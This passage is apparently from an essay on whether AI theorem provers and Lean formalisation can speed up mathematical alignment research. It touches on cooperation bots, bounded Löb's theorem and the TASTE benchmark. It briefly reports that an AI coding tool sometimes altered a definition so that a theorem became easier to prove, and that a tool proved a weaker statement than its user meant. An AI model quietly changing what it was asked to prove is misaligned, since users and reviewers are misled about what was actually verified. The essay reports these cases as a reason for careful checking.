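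The remaining two depend on a question about proof length that logicians have not answered. The same difficulty appears in a simpler pairing outside the eight, CupodTrollBot against DupocBot. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent is literally CupodBot. It finds no such proof about DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot would cooperate in return if it could prove this cooperation within its own limit. But that requires a proof that CupodTrollBot's search of length $k$ failed, and such a proof may itself be longer than $k$. AI agents wrote the code that reduces the problem to this question of length, but the question is still open.

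An AI model has also helped correct the theory's foundations. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if $k$ is large enough, and the original argument relied on a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length that Critch published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof while checking open problems for Levine, and proposed a repair. The gap had remained for seven years, although specialists had reviewed the paper for the journal. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code includes a proof of a version of the theorem.

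Computer proof checking weakens one of the main arguments for established formalisms, which is that they come with reviewers who can find errors. Anyone who trusts Lean and the logic library that Duclaux and colleagues used has to read only the theorems and ten further definitions, because the computer checks the other 159,000 lines. With such checking, the reviewers who found gaps in MIRI's proofs in 2016 could have spent their time on whether the definitions made sense.

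The case is weaker evidence that one person with a definition is now enough. Six people wrote the paper, and they took the open problems from Critch, Dennis and Russell and some of the competing programs from a 2013 forum tournament. AI checked and extended results, as a research community would, but people had already chosen the questions.

A smaller project would test the idea more directly. A mathematician's proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, seeks between \$7,000 and \$30,000 to put work by Kosoy, John Wentworth and MIRI into Lean, including logical induction. The applicant would write every definition and theorem statement by hand, having seen an AI coding tool occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. AI would write most of the proofs, and a separate program would check that each one proves the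 original statement. Short test theorems would help show that each definition behaves as intended.

Such precautions matter more for new formalisms. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. Levine gives the example of a tool that correctly proves a weaker statement than its user meant. Thousands of people know what a statement in algebraic geometry should be, but perhaps only the inventor of a month-old definition knows what a statement about it should be.

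### When the definition is the hard part

The Manifund applicant concedes that alignment theory "currently seems to be more bottlenecked by coming up with good definitions and conjectures" than by proofs. People would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but they have no good mathematical definition of "safe".

Bessis thinks definitions are often the hard part even in pure mathematics. He considers one result from an unpublished paper the second best of his career, although its proof takes only a few pages. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. He later used one of the paper's definitions to solve a classical conjecture, and his reputation came from solving the conjecture.

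In Bessis's account, mathematicians reward theorems because they are easier to judge than concepts, and because a hard theorem used to be good evidence of a new idea. AI breaks that connection if it can prove such a theorem without developing a concept that others can use. He quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on an early test of AI systems, ten research questions released in February 2026. The human authors had often invented useful objects and terms while solving them, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead".

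Bessis's view of what AI could prove was soon outdated. He described the February questions as technical lemmas, several "oceans" away from work that wins a Fields Medal, and by October OpenAI's model had reached that level. He may be equally wrong about AI's ability to develop concepts, and he himself expects machines to surpass people at that eventually. But concepts might take longer. Developers can train a model on millions of proof attempts because Lean can check whether each one is correct, whereas no program can check whether a definition captures what people mean by an agent or a goal.

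In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested a related kind of judgement by asking models to pick the better of two AI safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that an earlier, internal version of Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems using about \$2,000 of computing.

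With only 92 pairs, chance typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so the test can't show whether models are getting worse. It also covers safety proposals in general, not definitions. Still, systems that struggle to recognise a promising proposal are probably not yet good at recognising a promising concept.

Producing candidates is no longer difficult. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models wrote about 200 pages of open problems for Levine in one night. Levine had a second model check whether the problems were well posed, still open and plausibly relevant to safety, and the problems that passed became the start of a public collection. So a model judged relevance, and *TASTE* found models weak at that kind of judgement.

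The same difficulty came up in some earlier discussions of AI provers. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* aims to refute the claim that a proof oracle would not help alignment at all. One reader objected that most of the suggested uses required first stating the problem formally, and that some would need a strongly superhuman intelligence to do so. Its author replied that perhaps two or three of the ideas were practical.

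The case against expecting much from AI provers treats finding definitions and proving theorems as separate jobs, but mathematicians rarely work that way. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who says he cares most about definitions. Scholze thinks the right ones emerge from problems that cannot be solved without a new concept, and that nobody can find them by pure thought.

Alignment researchers have often learned that a definition was wrong by working out its consequences. One definition of goal-directedness counts a rock as a perfect agent, and a proof that it fits every possible behaviour is enough to reject it. Soares and colleagues had to work through a theorem to discover that their indifferent agent would build an arm to press its own shutdown button. A researcher with an AI prover could run hundreds of such tests on each draft definition overnight. This would help inventors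 of new formalisms most, since definitions in established fields have already survived decades of use.

Suppose that, in the twenty-year theory that is only 20% proof work, half of the other sixteen years goes into discovering that draft definitions fail, and that AI speeds this up a hundredfold too. The theory then takes about eight years instead of sixteen. That would fit within the decade or two of extra time that Manheim hoped oversight might provide, but it would still be too late for someone who expects powerful AI in five years.
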